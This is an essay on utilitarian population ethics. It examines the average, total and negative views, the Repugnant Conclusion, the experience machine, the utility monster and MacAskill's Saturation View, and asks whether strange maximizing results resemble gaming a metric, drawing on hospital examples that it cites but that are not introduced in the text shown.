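Suppose 20 people live on an island. Ten have lives at level 8 on some scale of well-being, and the other ten have lives at level 2, which is poor but still worth living. According to the *average view*, the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. If somebody painlessly kills the second group in their sleep, the average rises from 5 to 8, although none of the survivors is better off. The total falls from 100 to 80, so a utilitarian who maximizes total well-being would condemn the killing.

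Parfit (1984) makes this objection in *Reasons and Persons* to averaging only over the people who are alive after we act. He says this view absurdly implies that it would be better to kill everyone except the most ecstatic. He also gives the best reply, which is to average over everyone who ever lives. Killing someone then shortens their life but doesn't remove it from the average. If the ten worse-off islanders are killed halfway through lives that would have been worth 2, their lives are worth 1 each. The average across all 20 lives falls from 5 to 4.5, so the killing makes things worse.

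This reply covers killing but not births. If the parents of the second group had never had children, the average over all lives would have been 8. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, point out that the average view can count even the addition of a very good life as bad. If a world has one inhabitant, adding a professor in a rich country who is only slightly less well off than that person lowers the average. The view therefore counts the professor's existence as a change for the worse, even though she has an excellent life and harms nobody.

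Averaging also gives strange results when everyone is miserable. Parfit imagines two ways human history might end. In the first, the last generation is ten innocent people who suffer agony for 50 years. In the second, it is ten million innocent people who suffer just as badly for 50 years minus a day. The last generation's average life is slightly less bad in the second ending, so anyone who averages over the people then alive must prefer it, though it contains almost a million times as much suffering. Averaging over everyone who ever lives avoids this result if earlier generations had good lives, because ten million terrible lives lower the average more than ten do. But if everyone before them had suffered at least as badly, the second ending would still have the better average, because it adds more people with slightly less terrible lives.

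Some defenders of the average would reply that these comparisons misuse it. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), John Q treats utilitarianism as a guide for families and governments, which have to make choices about actual populations. A couple deciding whether to have a child should compare the family with the child to the family without, giving equal weight to everyone in each family and none to a child who will never exist. He thinks the one-person world is irrelevant because humans are social animals and live badly alone. On this approach, killing is presumably not a legitimate way to raise the average either, since the victims belong to the community whose members the government is supposed to weigh equally. This is a sensible defense of the average as a rule for population policy, but it is less help to anyone who thinks the average is what makes one outcome better than another.

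The main alternative is the *total view*, on which the best outcome is the one with the most well-being altogether. It seems that a woman should postpone pregnancy if her child would otherwise have a worse life, even though she will have a different child if she waits, so waiting makes no particular child better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that the total view easily accounts for this, which is part of its appeal, but also implies that enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality of life.

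Suppose 1,000 people would have wonderful lives, each at level 90, for a total of 90,000. If instead there were 100,000 people with lives only just worth living, each at level 1, the total would be 100,000. The total view therefore ranks the second population higher. Parfit's version starts with at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. According to the total view, there must be some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit calls this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. He compares the larger population to a heap of bottles that each contain one drop of milk but together contain more milk than a smaller number of full bottles.

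The total includes the quality of each life only as an amount to add to the others, so it doesn't show that nobody in the larger population has a life anyone would envy.

A defender of the total view can reply that critics are picturing the wrong lives. John Q, for example, describes the children the total view would create as having miserable lives. But Parfit asks us to imagine drab lives with very little happiness that are still worth living for the people who have them. If we pity those people, we are probably imagining lives worse than the example specifies. The defender can add that nobody has a good sense of how much value 100,000 such lives contain, let alone billions of billions.

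The reply has some force, but Parfit anticipated part of it. He admits that we could never face a choice between his two populations, because no stock of resources would produce the most happiness if it were spread so thinly. He calls this a merely technical impossibility. We can easily imagine a life barely worth living, and we can imagine a great many of them. We can also picture the drab lives quite vividly and still prefer the smaller population.

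Defenders of the total view also reply that its rivals are no better. Some philosophers have proposed that each extra life adds less value as the population grows, so that the value added by numbers never passes a ceiling. Spears and Stefánsson assumed that adding someone who is very well off by today's standards never makes the world worse, and that the future will be long and prosperous. On these assumptions, they found that such views still rank some populations of barely worthwhile lives above some populations of very well-off people. This result is weaker than Parfit's conclusion, because it doesn't imply that every flourishing population is worse than some population of barely worthwhile lives. But anyone who rejected the total view for ranking drab lives above flourishing ones should be uncomfortable with these views too.

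The third way of counting puts suffering first. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that happiness and suffering are not morally symmetrical, and that governments should aim to minimize avoidable suffering rather than maximize happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would certainly reduce suffering. If only reducing suffering matters, the ruler has a duty to use it. The case would be stronger still if the weapon could destroy all sentient life.

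Suppose a thousand people will each have 100 units of happiness and one unit of suffering during the rest of their lives. The ruler can reduce the total suffering from 1,000 units to zero. Doing so would also destroy 100,000 units of happiness, but the *negative view* ignores that loss because it counts only suffering.

The best short reply on Popper's behalf is that he offered the principle of minimizing suffering as one guide to public policy, alongside others such as tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and no tolerant government would exterminate its citizens. This protects Popper, but it requires admitting that something besides suffering matters. A stricter defender could count frustrated preferences as a kind of suffering or harm. Most people want very much to go on living, so even a painless death would add a great deal to the total that the ruler is supposed to reduce. But people's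 lives also contain many frustrated preferences, and over enough generations these might add up to more than the ones the weapon would frustrate.

The defender can also say that the total view has a version of the same problem. If the ruler could painlessly replace everyone with a population of slightly happier people, the total view would seem to imply that he should.

A theory that values happiness can still come close to Smart's conclusion. Parfit considers a view on which the value of happiness has an upper limit in any period, but the badness of suffering has none. He applies it to a future in which nearly everyone has a far better life than most people have now, but one person in every ten billion has a painful disease and a life not worth living. As this population grows, the extra happiness stops adding value while the extra suffering keeps making the outcome worse. Once the population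 is large enough, the theory implies that it would be better if nobody existed. Parfit rejects the theory, partly because it would count the same people as a great good if they lived in different centuries and as a great evil if they all lived in the same century.

### Creating desires in order to satisfy them

Many utilitarians think well-being consists in getting what one wants. One way to measure this is to give each satisfied desire a positive score that depends on its strength, give each frustrated desire a negative one, and add up the scores. Parfit calls theories of this kind *summative* and objects to them with a story about a drug.

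Someone injects a woman with an addictive drug. From then on, she wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would become unpleasant only if she had to wait more than an hour, and she never does, because she has an ample supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her life goes on as before. She didn't want to become an addict and would like to be cured, but these desires are much weaker than her desire for the drug each morning.

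Suppose her morning desire for the injection has a strength of 10, and her wish to be cured, which goes unsatisfied every day, has a strength of 4. In a year, the injections add 3,650 to her score and the frustrated wish subtracts 1,460. According to a summative theory, the person who addicted her has improved her life by 2,190 units a year. But she has gained nothing, because each morning after the injection she is in the same position as if she had never wanted it, except that she now has to carry supplies around.

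The summative theory ignores whether a desire was worth having. Parfit shows that we can't fix this by excluding every desire that the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has a strong desire for it to stop, and she would prefer not to have that desire, since she would then not be in pain. If her desire didn't count, the theory would imply that the pain wasn't bad for her.

Parfit's own reply on behalf of the preference view is better. He suggests counting only *global* preferences, which are preferences about a whole life or a substantial part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer a life without the addiction, both before and after the first injection. Her desires each morning don't count separately, because she has already taken them into account when deciding which kind of life she prefers.

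This gives the right answer about Parfit's drug, but it may not work for every drug. Suppose a stronger drug also made the addict prefer, calmly and on reflection, a whole life of injections. Parfit says we should consider the preferences she would have in each of the lives open to her, and favor the life in which her strongest preferences are satisfied. If the drug makes her new preference strong enough, the addicted life again counts as better. A defender could refuse to count preferences that a drug produced, but would then have to explain why preferences that come from upbringing or advertising are any better.

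Parfit also describes a choice within a single life that resembles the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone can have 50 wonderful years, or an indefinite number of years that are never bad but contain only a few small pleasures each day. A summative theory favors the second life if it is long enough. Parfit favors the first, and thinks he would probably prefer it whichever life he had, if he considered each as a whole. So the problem of many small pleasures outweighing something splendid arises even when no extra people are created.

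### Pleasure and nothing else

*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks readers whether they would connect themselves for life to a device that could give them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Nobody would have to stay outside to look after others, because the others could connect too.

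If pleasure were all that mattered, a well-chosen program in Nozick's experience machine should be at least as good as any real life. But Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in, and he suggested three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality that human beings didn't make.

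He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn us into the kind of people we want to be, and a result machine would produce any change in the world that we would have made. He thought even all the machines together would leave something out, because they would be living our lives for us. In a 1989 version, he added that few parents would want their child to have a happy life that depended entirely on deception, with friends who only pretended to admire her work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful.

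The experience machine is a problem for hedonists in particular. Someone who thinks well-being is getting what you want can object to it, because a person who wants to write a great novel doesn't write one in the machine.

Hedonists can reply that our reluctance to enter the machine is poor evidence about what is good for us. We may be afraid that it will break down, or be attached to the life we have. To test this, suppose instead that you learned you had spent your whole life in a machine, and that you could leave for a real life of about the same quality, in which you would know nobody. Many people would at least hesitate. If contact with reality were as valuable as Nozick thinks, it seems they should want to leave immediately.

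This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Someone may prefer to stay because she loves the people she thinks she knows, and still feel, when she learns that they don't exist, that she has lost something terrible. Nozick's example of the deceived child is especially hard for hedonists because it involves nothing unfamiliar or technological, and most parents would still rather the child's friends were sincere.

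A more extreme case removes the person in the tank. If pleasure is the only good, and some other arrangement of matter could produce it more efficiently than a human body, it would be best to arrange as much matter as possible that way. People sometimes call the result *hedonium*. It might consist of trillions of copies of a single moment, such as the first mouthful of cold water after a long walk, with nobody who remembers the walk or does anything afterwards. Parfit quotes an older version of this idea from a writer called Mackay, who compared sentient beings to boilers. Just as an engineer chooses the boilers that make the best use of coal, Mackay wrote, justice will choose the beings that are most efficient at turning resources into happiness.

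Hedonists reply that we fail to imagine this case properly. We picture warehouses of equipment and feel that they would be worthless, as they would be if nothing inside felt anything. But by stipulation, the pleasure in this case is real and as intense as the best moments of our lives. If such a moment is good when it happens to us, a hedonist can ask why it should be worth less without memories before it or plans after it.

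One answer is that the value of the moment partly depends on its place in a life. The water tastes wonderful to the walker, but she also enjoys it *as* the end of a walk. Some hedonists might respond that pleasure as rich as hers couldn't exist without something like a life around it, so hedonium would contain people. That might be true, but it makes the value of people depend on a fact about how minds work. If scientists discovered that such pleasure could exist without a life, the hedonist would have to say that lives were unnecessary.

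### One enormous beneficiary

Nozick's other well-known objection to utilitarianism, also from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, concerns how well-being is distributed. He imagined a *utility monster*, a being who always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose an ordinary person loses at most 5 units of well-being by giving up a loaf of bread, while the monster gains 10 from each loaf, however many it has already eaten. Total well-being is then highest if the monster gets all the bread and everyone else starves.

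Total well-being does not depend on who receives it. Utilitarianism therefore counts a loss to one person and a larger gain to another as a net gain, much as someone might accept an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache. But when one person takes the pain and another gets the benefit, the person who takes the pain is not compensated.

John Q replies to Nozick's utility monster by pointing out that resources normally do less good the more of them a person has. On his view, taking money from a trillionaire to make ten other people significantly better off is an improvement. This is a good reason to think that utilitarian governments wouldn't favor the very rich, but Nozick defined the monster as an exception to the rule that resources do less good the more a person has.

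Parfit's reply is stronger. For the monster to outweigh billions of people on starvation rations, its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as any life we know. He compares the difference to the gap between our lives and those of oysters, if oysters are conscious. We can't really imagine such a being, and if we could, we might be less sure that we were entitled to equality with it. Parfit thinks the objection still has some force, since even a case that would require different laws of nature can partly test a principle. But our difficulty in imagining the monster is a reason not to trust our reaction to it very far.

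In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) imagines a utility monster that starts out suffering on an enormous scale, which our resources would relieve very efficiently. Giving the monster our resources then looks much less outrageous, and may even seem admirable. Chappell thinks this should make us reconsider the force of the original objection.

It does suggest that people aren't simply objecting to the monster's efficiency. However, a critic can accept both reactions by giving extra weight to whoever is worst off. That would explain why we should help the suffering monster and not the blissful one. Total well-being doesn't reflect this distinction, since each unit counts equally whoever receives it. The critic can also point out that, on the total view, we should keep giving the monster bread after its suffering has ended, until it is happier than anyone has ever been.

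*Humans are utility monsters* argues that the critics are inconsistent. It imagines one monster with a million victims, then multiplies both numbers by nine billion, which gives roughly the number of human beings and a number of victims that ants alone could supply. People who are horrified by the monster still build dams without adding up the harm to the squirrels in the valley. The comparison is uncomfortable, but it supports utilitarianism less than it seems to. The builders have given the squirrels' losses almost no weight, which utilitarians usually condemn, instead of weighing them against human gains and finding the gains larger.

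### Which cases resemble the hospitals?

Hospital B changed who was counted, and hospital C kept patients alive to day 30, but they did not recover. A utilitarian case resembles theirs if the score rises without an increase in what made that version of the theory attractive.

| Case | How the score rises | What the score leaves out | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the less happy | Changing who is counted | The loss to those who die | Hospital B |
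| Many drab lives | Changing who is counted | How good each life is | An unwelcome ranking |
| Painless extinction | Changing who is counted | All happiness | Hospital B or an unwelcome ranking |
| The addict | Changing what people want | Whether the desire was worth having | Factories that made gas to destroy it |
| The experience machine and hedonium | Supplying only the thing counted | Action, truth and a life as a whole | Hospital C |
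| The utility monster | Moving resources | Who receives the well-being | An unwelcome ranking |

The killing on the island is the closest match to B. People are attracted to the average view because they care about how well people live, not just how many there are. Killing the second group improves no one's life and only removes the low scores from the calculation, as B's managers did when they turned away the sickest patients. Averaging over everyone who ever lives corrects this in much the same way as the proposal to publish results for all patients with an illness, including those the surgeons refuse.

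Parfit's ten million people in agony also resemble B's patients, though less obviously. B brought in healthier people who would have lived anyway, and adding people whose agony is a day shorter likewise improves their generation's average without helping anyone. Not having children is different, because nobody is in the position of a refused patient. If the island's parents decide against having children who would live at level 2, the average is higher, but no one exists who has lost anything.

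Extinction is harder to classify, because people want less suffering for different reasons. Most want it for the sake of those who suffer, and hope they will go on to have better lives. For these people, Smart's ruler is like a hospital that eliminates surgical deaths by no longer performing surgery. But someone might sincerely believe that the absence of suffering is the only thing worth having. By her standard, the ruler has achieved the best possible result without exploiting a loophole, though she may still have to explain why so few people would agree with her.

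The addict's case is more like that of the Russian plants than that of either hospital. The plants produced extra waste gas and then earned credits for destroying it, and in both her case and theirs, everyone would have been at least as well off if the problem had never existed.

Creating desires isn't always a way of gaming the preference view. A teacher who gets a child to love music also creates desires that the child will spend years satisfying. This seems different from the syringe case because the child benefits from the music and will probably be glad to have learned to want it. Under a summative theory, though, the two cases differ only in the strength and number of the desires created.

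The experience machine looks like C, at least to people who value happiness as part of a life that is going well. The machine provides the feeling of friendship without friends, as the ventilators provided survival without recovery. But the patients in C gained at most a few days, unconscious or nearly so, while the person in the machine gets a lifetime of bliss and may have chosen it. Even Nozick allows that a limited time on the machine could be acceptable, so what it provides is worth something. Hedonium is a closer match to C, because it removes the person who might have enjoyed the pleasure. If someone destroyed the human race to make room for it, the case would also resemble B, because the people with the lower scores would no longer be counted.

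A committed hedonist will deny that anything is missing from either case and will regard the machine as more like hospital A. Both sides agree about what the machine does, so examining it can't settle their dispute over whether pleasure is a sign of a good life or the whole of it.

In both the drab population and the utility monster, the total is higher because there really is more well-being, so neither involves a trick of this kind. The lives at level 1 are worth living, and a critic who says otherwise has changed the example. The monster enjoys the bread more than we would. Parfit calls his drab population another utility monster, in which the extra happiness comes from more lives instead of one extraordinarily happy life. Both rankings follow directly from the total view, however unwelcome they are.

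The Repugnant Conclusion can look more like a loophole than it is because people imagine somebody carrying it out. A ruler who took almost everything from 1,000 flourishing people to support 99,000 new ones would wrong the first thousand. But Parfit asks only which of two outcomes would be better, and he points out that we could imagine a history in which nobody had ever been better off than the people with drab lives, so nobody had lost anything. The utility monster's neighbors, by contrast, lose almost everything. Although the monster hasn't inflated the total, they can complain that the total gives no weight to how little each of them has left.

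## If utilitarianism is true, is anything being cheated?

A critic who calls hedonium or the drab population a loophole in utilitarianism has to say what purpose it defeats. Hospital C's doctors defeated the fund's purpose, which was to prevent deaths, but it is hard to say whose purpose a world full of hedonium would defeat.

1. Either total well-being is what goodness consists in, or it only measures goodness.
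2. If goodness consists in total well-being, anyone who raises the total does good and defeats no purpose.
3. If the total only measures goodness, raising it may do no good. But someone who raises it believing that she is doing good has made a mistake, which is different from cheating.
4. So nobody cheats merely by raising total well-being in a strange way.

People can still be cheated on this view. A trader who defrauds her clients and gives the money to a hospital has cheated the clients, whatever the effect on total well-being. Saying that well-being is one good among several doesn't help the critic, because total well-being is then only a proxy and premise 3 applies.

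### If the total is the good

If utilitarianism is true, whoever brings about the drab population has done more good than someone who settles for less total welfare. Most people find that hard to accept, but there is an argument for it based on comparing three worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1,000 people at level 90 | 90,000 |
| Mixed | The same 1,000 people at level 91, and 99,000 others at level 0.05 | 95,950 |
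| Drab | The same 100,000 people as in Mixed, all at level 1 | 100,000 |

Everyone in Flourishing is better off in Mixed, and the extra people in Mixed have lives worth living, so Mixed seems at least as good. Drab has the same people as Mixed, more well-being and no inequality, so it seems better than Mixed. If both comparisons are right, Drab is better than Flourishing. This is a version of the Mere Addition Paradox. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons or deny that together they imply it.

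In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (*Utilitas*, 2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues, including philosophers and economists, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They see no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense just because so many plausible theories imply the conclusion, and they add that a theory's other properties may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion would count in a theory's favor.

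The signatories disagree about why this is so. Some think the intuition is unreliable, partly because people tend to imagine themselves into the populations they compare. Someone who pictures herself first in Flourishing and then in Drab will prefer to live in Flourishing, but her comparison leaves out the people in Drab, at least 99,000 of them, who would not exist in Flourishing. Others think arguments like the one above are good evidence that the conclusion is true. Still others point out that no government will ever face the choice, so theories that differ on it may have the same implications for every real policy.

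The statement helps a utilitarian less than one might expect from the number of signatures. It isn't a survey, so we can't tell from it how many experts would have refused to sign. It also covers only the Repugnant Conclusion. The point about real policies, for example, doesn't help with Parfit's addict, since addictive drugs exist. And a defender of the total view can't use one of the reasons. Some signatories doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. If they are right, the Repugnant Conclusion may be ill-defined, but the total view would be too, because it needs a zero level to determine which extra lives raise the total.

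Still, the statement makes a reasonable case that an unwelcome verdict alone doesn't refute a theory. If the critic thinks this verdict is bad enough to refute utilitarianism, she should say the theory is false. Accusing the person who acted on it of cheating adds nothing to her objection.

### If the total is only a summary

People often arrive at moral theories through *reflective equilibrium*, which means adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until they agree. The judgments that favor adding up well-being come mostly from modest cases, such as relieving five people's pain rather than one person's. Adding up well-being might match those judgments very well and still lead to badly wrong conclusions in other cases.

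Suppose the real value of *n* similar good lives is *n* divided by (1 + *n*/1,000,000,000,000). For a billion lives, the simple total is too high by 0.1%, which nobody could detect from their judgments about cases. For a trillion lives it is twice the real value, and for a thousand trillion it is about a thousand times too high. Somebody who created a thousand trillion such lives would have made the same kind of mistake as hospital A's managers, who pushed a measure beyond the range where it was sound.

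However, our reactions to a thousand trillion lives were also shaped by very different cases, so the critic can't assume that her intuition is reliable where the formula fails. Zuber and colleagues mention one response, which is to give more weight to cases that matter in practice than to cases that could never arise. That would be a reason neither to trust the total in extreme cases nor to reject it because of them.

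Some of the problem cases are close to ordinary life. Parfit's addict is one woman with one drug, and Nozick's deceived child could live next door. If the usual judgments about these two are right, some theories of well-being leave out something important even in familiar circumstances.

On this side of the dilemma, an agent can be cheating rather than simply mistaken, but only if she knows better. Suppose a foundation director's bonus depends on how much the foundation adds to total well-being. She believes that the total is only a rough summary of what matters and that hedonium is worthless, but she pays for a warehouse of it and collects the bonus. She is gaming the measure, much as the contractors in Texarkana did, and her trustees can accuse her of bad faith. A colleague who did the same because he sincerely thought the warehouse was wonderful would only be making a philosophical mistake.

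### Aiming off for the wind

Even if utilitarianism is true and the good is total well-being, people can only act on estimates of that total, so things can still go wrong when the estimates are wrong.

Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Utilitarianism provides a criterion, so it doesn't imply that people should constantly calculate totals. If calculating leads to worse results than following ordinary rules, then by the utilitarian criterion people should follow the rules.

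Chappell explains this with an archer on a windy day. A naive archer aims straight at the target, and the wind carries the arrow wide. A better archer allows for the wind by aiming to one side, so she may look as if she has given up on the target, but she hits it. Similarly, a naive utilitarian breaks a promise or steals whenever a quick calculation favors it. A prudent one knows that such calculations are often wrong, because people lack information, favor themselves and forget that others will follow their example.

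Suppose a charity's treasurer calculates that stealing from a donor would do 100 units of good. But people who reach conclusions like this are right only one time in ten, and the other nine thefts each do 50 units of harm, because the thief is caught and donors stop giving. The expected value of the theft is then 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50, or −35. The treasurer's figure of 100 overstates the expected value because it leaves out the chance that she is wrong.

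An obvious objection is that a large enough benefit, such as helping to save humanity from extinction, could justify the theft even if the chance of success is small. Chappell replies that high stakes make prudence more important, since a theft may damage the cause it was meant to fund. This reply works if the possible harm grows along with the possible benefit. If both are a million times larger, the expected value is −35 million. But if a successful theft would do 1,000 units of good and a failed one would still do only 50 units of harm, the expected value is +55. Chappell thinks real cases are hardly ever like that, and he is probably right, but he accepts that exceptions are imaginable. He adds that the same is true of any rival theory that allows rights to be overridden in an emergency.

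The archer also has an advantage over the utilitarian, because she can see where her arrows land. A treasurer who steals once may never find out whether she did more good than harm, and a thief who has never been caught may conclude that her judgment is excellent. A prudent utilitarian therefore has to rely heavily on ordinary moral rules, which roughly contain what other people have learned over a long time.

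### Using the theory as an excuse

Some people appeal to the greater good without trying to achieve it. According to the *abusability objection*, utilitarianism is dangerous because it gives rights no weight of their own, so a ruler can excuse almost any atrocity by claiming it will be worth it in the end.

Utilitarians reply that people can misuse a true theory as easily as a false one. If a theory's influence makes people behave worse by its own standard, that may be a reason not to teach it, or even to hope that people believe something else. Philosophers call a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that people should not believe it. Any theory that allows exceptions could be self-effacing in some circumstances. If a demon threatened to torture everyone forever unless we gave up our true moral beliefs, most theories would imply that we should give them up, but this would not make the theories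 false.

Utilitarians can also defend strict penalties. Suppose an officer believes that torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a nuclear bomb. A utilitarian can hold that the torture might be right and still want the courts to imprison anyone who tortures. If millions of lives really are at stake, the officer should be willing to go to prison to save them, and if she isn't, we have good reason to doubt her account of the emergency.

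This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is false, but a weaker one to the charge that it is dangerous, because the worst abusers usually control the courts. Still, the objection identifies people who come close to cheating. A minister who wants to clear a poor district and picks whichever forecast shows that well-being will rise has gamed an estimate that other people rely on. She has misled the public and wronged the people who lose their homes, but she hasn't cheated utilitarianism, which implies that the clearance is wrong if it lowers well-being.

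### Does it matter what the agent was after?

A woman leaves her two granddaughters equal sums, on condition that each spends her share on whatever will add most to total well-being. Ada pays for cataract operations. Ruth thinks the condition is silly and looks for the most ridiculous way to satisfy it. She builds a barn for several million mice, which live very contentedly. Suppose that, to everyone's surprise, the mice add more well-being than the operations.

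Ruth did better than Ada by the utilitarian criterion, so utilitarianism gives no grounds for complaint. Her mockery makes no difference to the mice, just as it made no difference to hospital A's patients if the managers hired night nurses for the money. Whether she cheated depends on what her grandmother meant. If the grandmother was a convinced utilitarian who cared about mice, she got what she wanted. If she obviously had people in mind, Ruth exploited her wording and acted in bad faith toward her.

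A utilitarian can't condemn an act simply because the agent was looking for a loophole, but Ruth's motive does give him good reason to distrust her results and audit the barn. Ada searched for people she could help, while Ruth searched for the cheapest way to get a high figure, and cheap high figures are often mistakes. Either of them may pick an error, as the fund may when it rewards the highest-scoring hospital, but Ada at least has a reason to check whether her patients can see, whereas Ruth only needs the figure to withstand scrutiny.

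### A theory with a ceiling

Someone who thinks that the total only summarizes goodness can look for a better summary. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, offers one. It starts from the "Monoculture Problem". If resources are limited, the total view implies that we should find the kind of life that produces the most well-being for the resources it uses and make as many copies of it as we can. MacAskill thinks such a future would leave out much that is worth having, however happy the copies were.

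He imagines all possible kinds of experience as a color wheel with small lights above it. Each good experience feeds current to the light at its place on the wheel and to the lights nearby. Each light brightens as its current increases, but by less and less, and never passes a ceiling. The value of a world is the brightness from its good experiences minus a similar figure for its bad ones.

A simplified version uses a grid of nine squares. The middle square is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight are for stronger ones. A strong experience spreads its well-being equally over its own square and every square that touches it, while a weak one adds well-being only to the middle square. A square with *x* units of well-being has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1), which is always less than 1. These rules give the following results.

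| What the world contains | Total well-being | Value on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| One experience worth 6, in the middle of the top row | 6 | 3 |
| Two copies of that experience | 12 | 4 |
| That experience, and one worth 6 in the middle of the bottom row | 12 | 5 |
| Any number of copies of the first experience | No limit | Less than 6 |
| Any number of experiences of every strong kind | No limit | Less than 9 |
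| Any number of barely good experiences | No limit | Less than 1 |

No population of barely good experiences can match the single experience in the first row, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. MacAskill rejects the argument from Flourishing to Drab because he denies that its comparisons hold when one world has much less variety than the other. The ceiling also limits reckless gambling. Someone who could have a world worth 5 for certain should never risk it on less than a 5 in 9 chance of something better, whereas on the total view a big enough prize can justify a gamble at any odds.

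The ceiling is the hardest part to justify. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter asks why the brightness shouldn't follow a logarithm, which also rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. If the middle square's brightness were the natural logarithm of (1 + *x*), barely good experiences could outweigh a paradise worth 100 once they contained a total of about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> units of well-being. That amount is absurdly large, but Parfit's conclusion doesn't depend on it being small.

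So MacAskill has to rely on a stronger judgment than that each further copy matters less, namely that there is some rich and varied world that no number of copies of one life could beat. Anyone who shares that judgment accepts a ceiling on the value of copies. But a utilitarian who thinks each new happy person is as good as the last will see no reason to share it.

The ceiling also has strange effects. Suppose a vast population has put a billion units of well-being into each of the top six squares. Any number of further blissful lives of the same kind could then add at most 0.000000006 to the world's value. A single mild pleasure worth 0.01 would add about 0.005 if it were of a new kind in the bottom row. In another comment on the newsletter, a reader complains that one person's first taste of a sweet could therefore matter more than bliss for countless people. *The reified referent*, a post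 on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more generally that a change can't make a world better if no individual gains from it.

MacAskill answers examples like the sweet by saying that the full theory would have a far bigger grid, with at least trillions of trillions of squares, and that each square could take an enormous number of near-copies before its brightness leveled off. Its verdicts on ordinary choices would then be much the same as the total view's. The strange cases would be rare but still possible.

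The worst of these cases involves suffering. If the badness of suffering also has a ceiling, then once a world contains enough of one kind of torment, adding more barely lowers the world's value. Adding a trillion more victims along with one barely good life could count as an improvement. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. A torturer could add very little to the measured badness by using methods that are already common. This resembles hospital B's conduct more than the drab population did, because the victims suffer just as much but the metric barely counts them.

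### Do the alternatives escape?

Other rivals to the total view have similar problems. In *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, Spears and Budolfson (2019) argue that the average view and many others seem to avoid the conclusion only because philosophers have defined it too narrowly. The usual definition compares two complete populations that have nobody in common. But every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. Spears and Budolfson allow for such people and give this example, in which ten people have terrible lives at level −10 whatever we do.

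| Whom we add | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at level 9 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 people at level 0.000001 | −99.99 | −0.01 |

Here the average view favors adding the 10,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, while the total view favors the ten excellent lives.

Spears and Budolfson prove that this happens on a wide range of views, including the total view, the average view and views on which extra lives add less and less. Their main assumption is that a small group's effect on a population's overall level shrinks towards nothing as the rest of the population grows. In an enormous background population whose lives are slightly worse than barely good, adding a fixed number of excellent lives hardly changes the overall level. Adding enough barely good lives raises the overall level to theirs, even if we also add some lives of terrible suffering. Given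 some standard assumptions and a mild one about lives worth living, adding the barely good and terrible lives is therefore sometimes better than adding the excellent ones.

Some views reject the main assumption because they give special weight to the worst off. To include these views, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again to cover tiny benefits to people who already exist. In the published version, *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), they claim that any plausible way of ranking populations implies some instance of the conclusion, and that avoiding it therefore can't help us choose between theories.

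They admit that a looser definition was bound to include more theories, but insist that the cases they add are just as repugnant as Parfit's. That is open to dispute. Many people dislike Parfit's drab world because everything excellent has gone from it. In the example with ten terrible lives, the average view has a different but serious fault, because it treats misery as something that extra people can dilute. The proofs are better evidence that the rival theories have comparable faults than that they all share the same one.

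They also don't apply directly to the Saturation View, because they assume that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being. MacAskill denies this when one world is more varied. His grid still produces a case of the kind Spears and Budolfson describe. Suppose each of the eight strong kinds of experience already has a million units of well-being. Ten more strong experiences worth 10 each would add at most about 1.5 ten-billionths to the world's value, while a million barely good experiences worth 0.001 each would add about 3.6 ten-billionths.

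MacAskill says his view avoids repugnant additions, and by his definition it does. He fixes the background first and then asks whether barely good lives could outweigh any number of excellent ones, which on the grid they can't. Spears and Budolfson fix the number of excellent lives first and then look for a background that makes those lives matter less. Neither question is obviously the right one to ask, which supports Spears and Budolfson's advice not to choose a theory by whether it passes a single test.

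### Corrections and patches

Suppose the fund finds out what hospital C is doing and announces that it won't pay for any patient whose ventilator is switched off on day 31. C's doctors can wait until day 32. The new rule forbids one trick but includes no reason that would apply to the next one. If the fund decides instead to count patients who are living at home a year later, it has gone back to what it originally wanted. It would have had reason to prefer that count even if no hospital had ever misbehaved.

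We can judge changes to a moral theory in a similar way. A correction has some support beyond the embarrassing case that prompted it, and it explains why the old theory worked as well as it did. It also commits its supporters to verdicts on other cases, including some they would rather not accept.

Much of the Saturation View passes this test. People valued variety long before anyone worried about the Repugnant Conclusion, and most of us would choose a varied life over one perfect afternoon repeated forever. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate enough until conditions become extreme. He has also ended up with some verdicts he didn't want.

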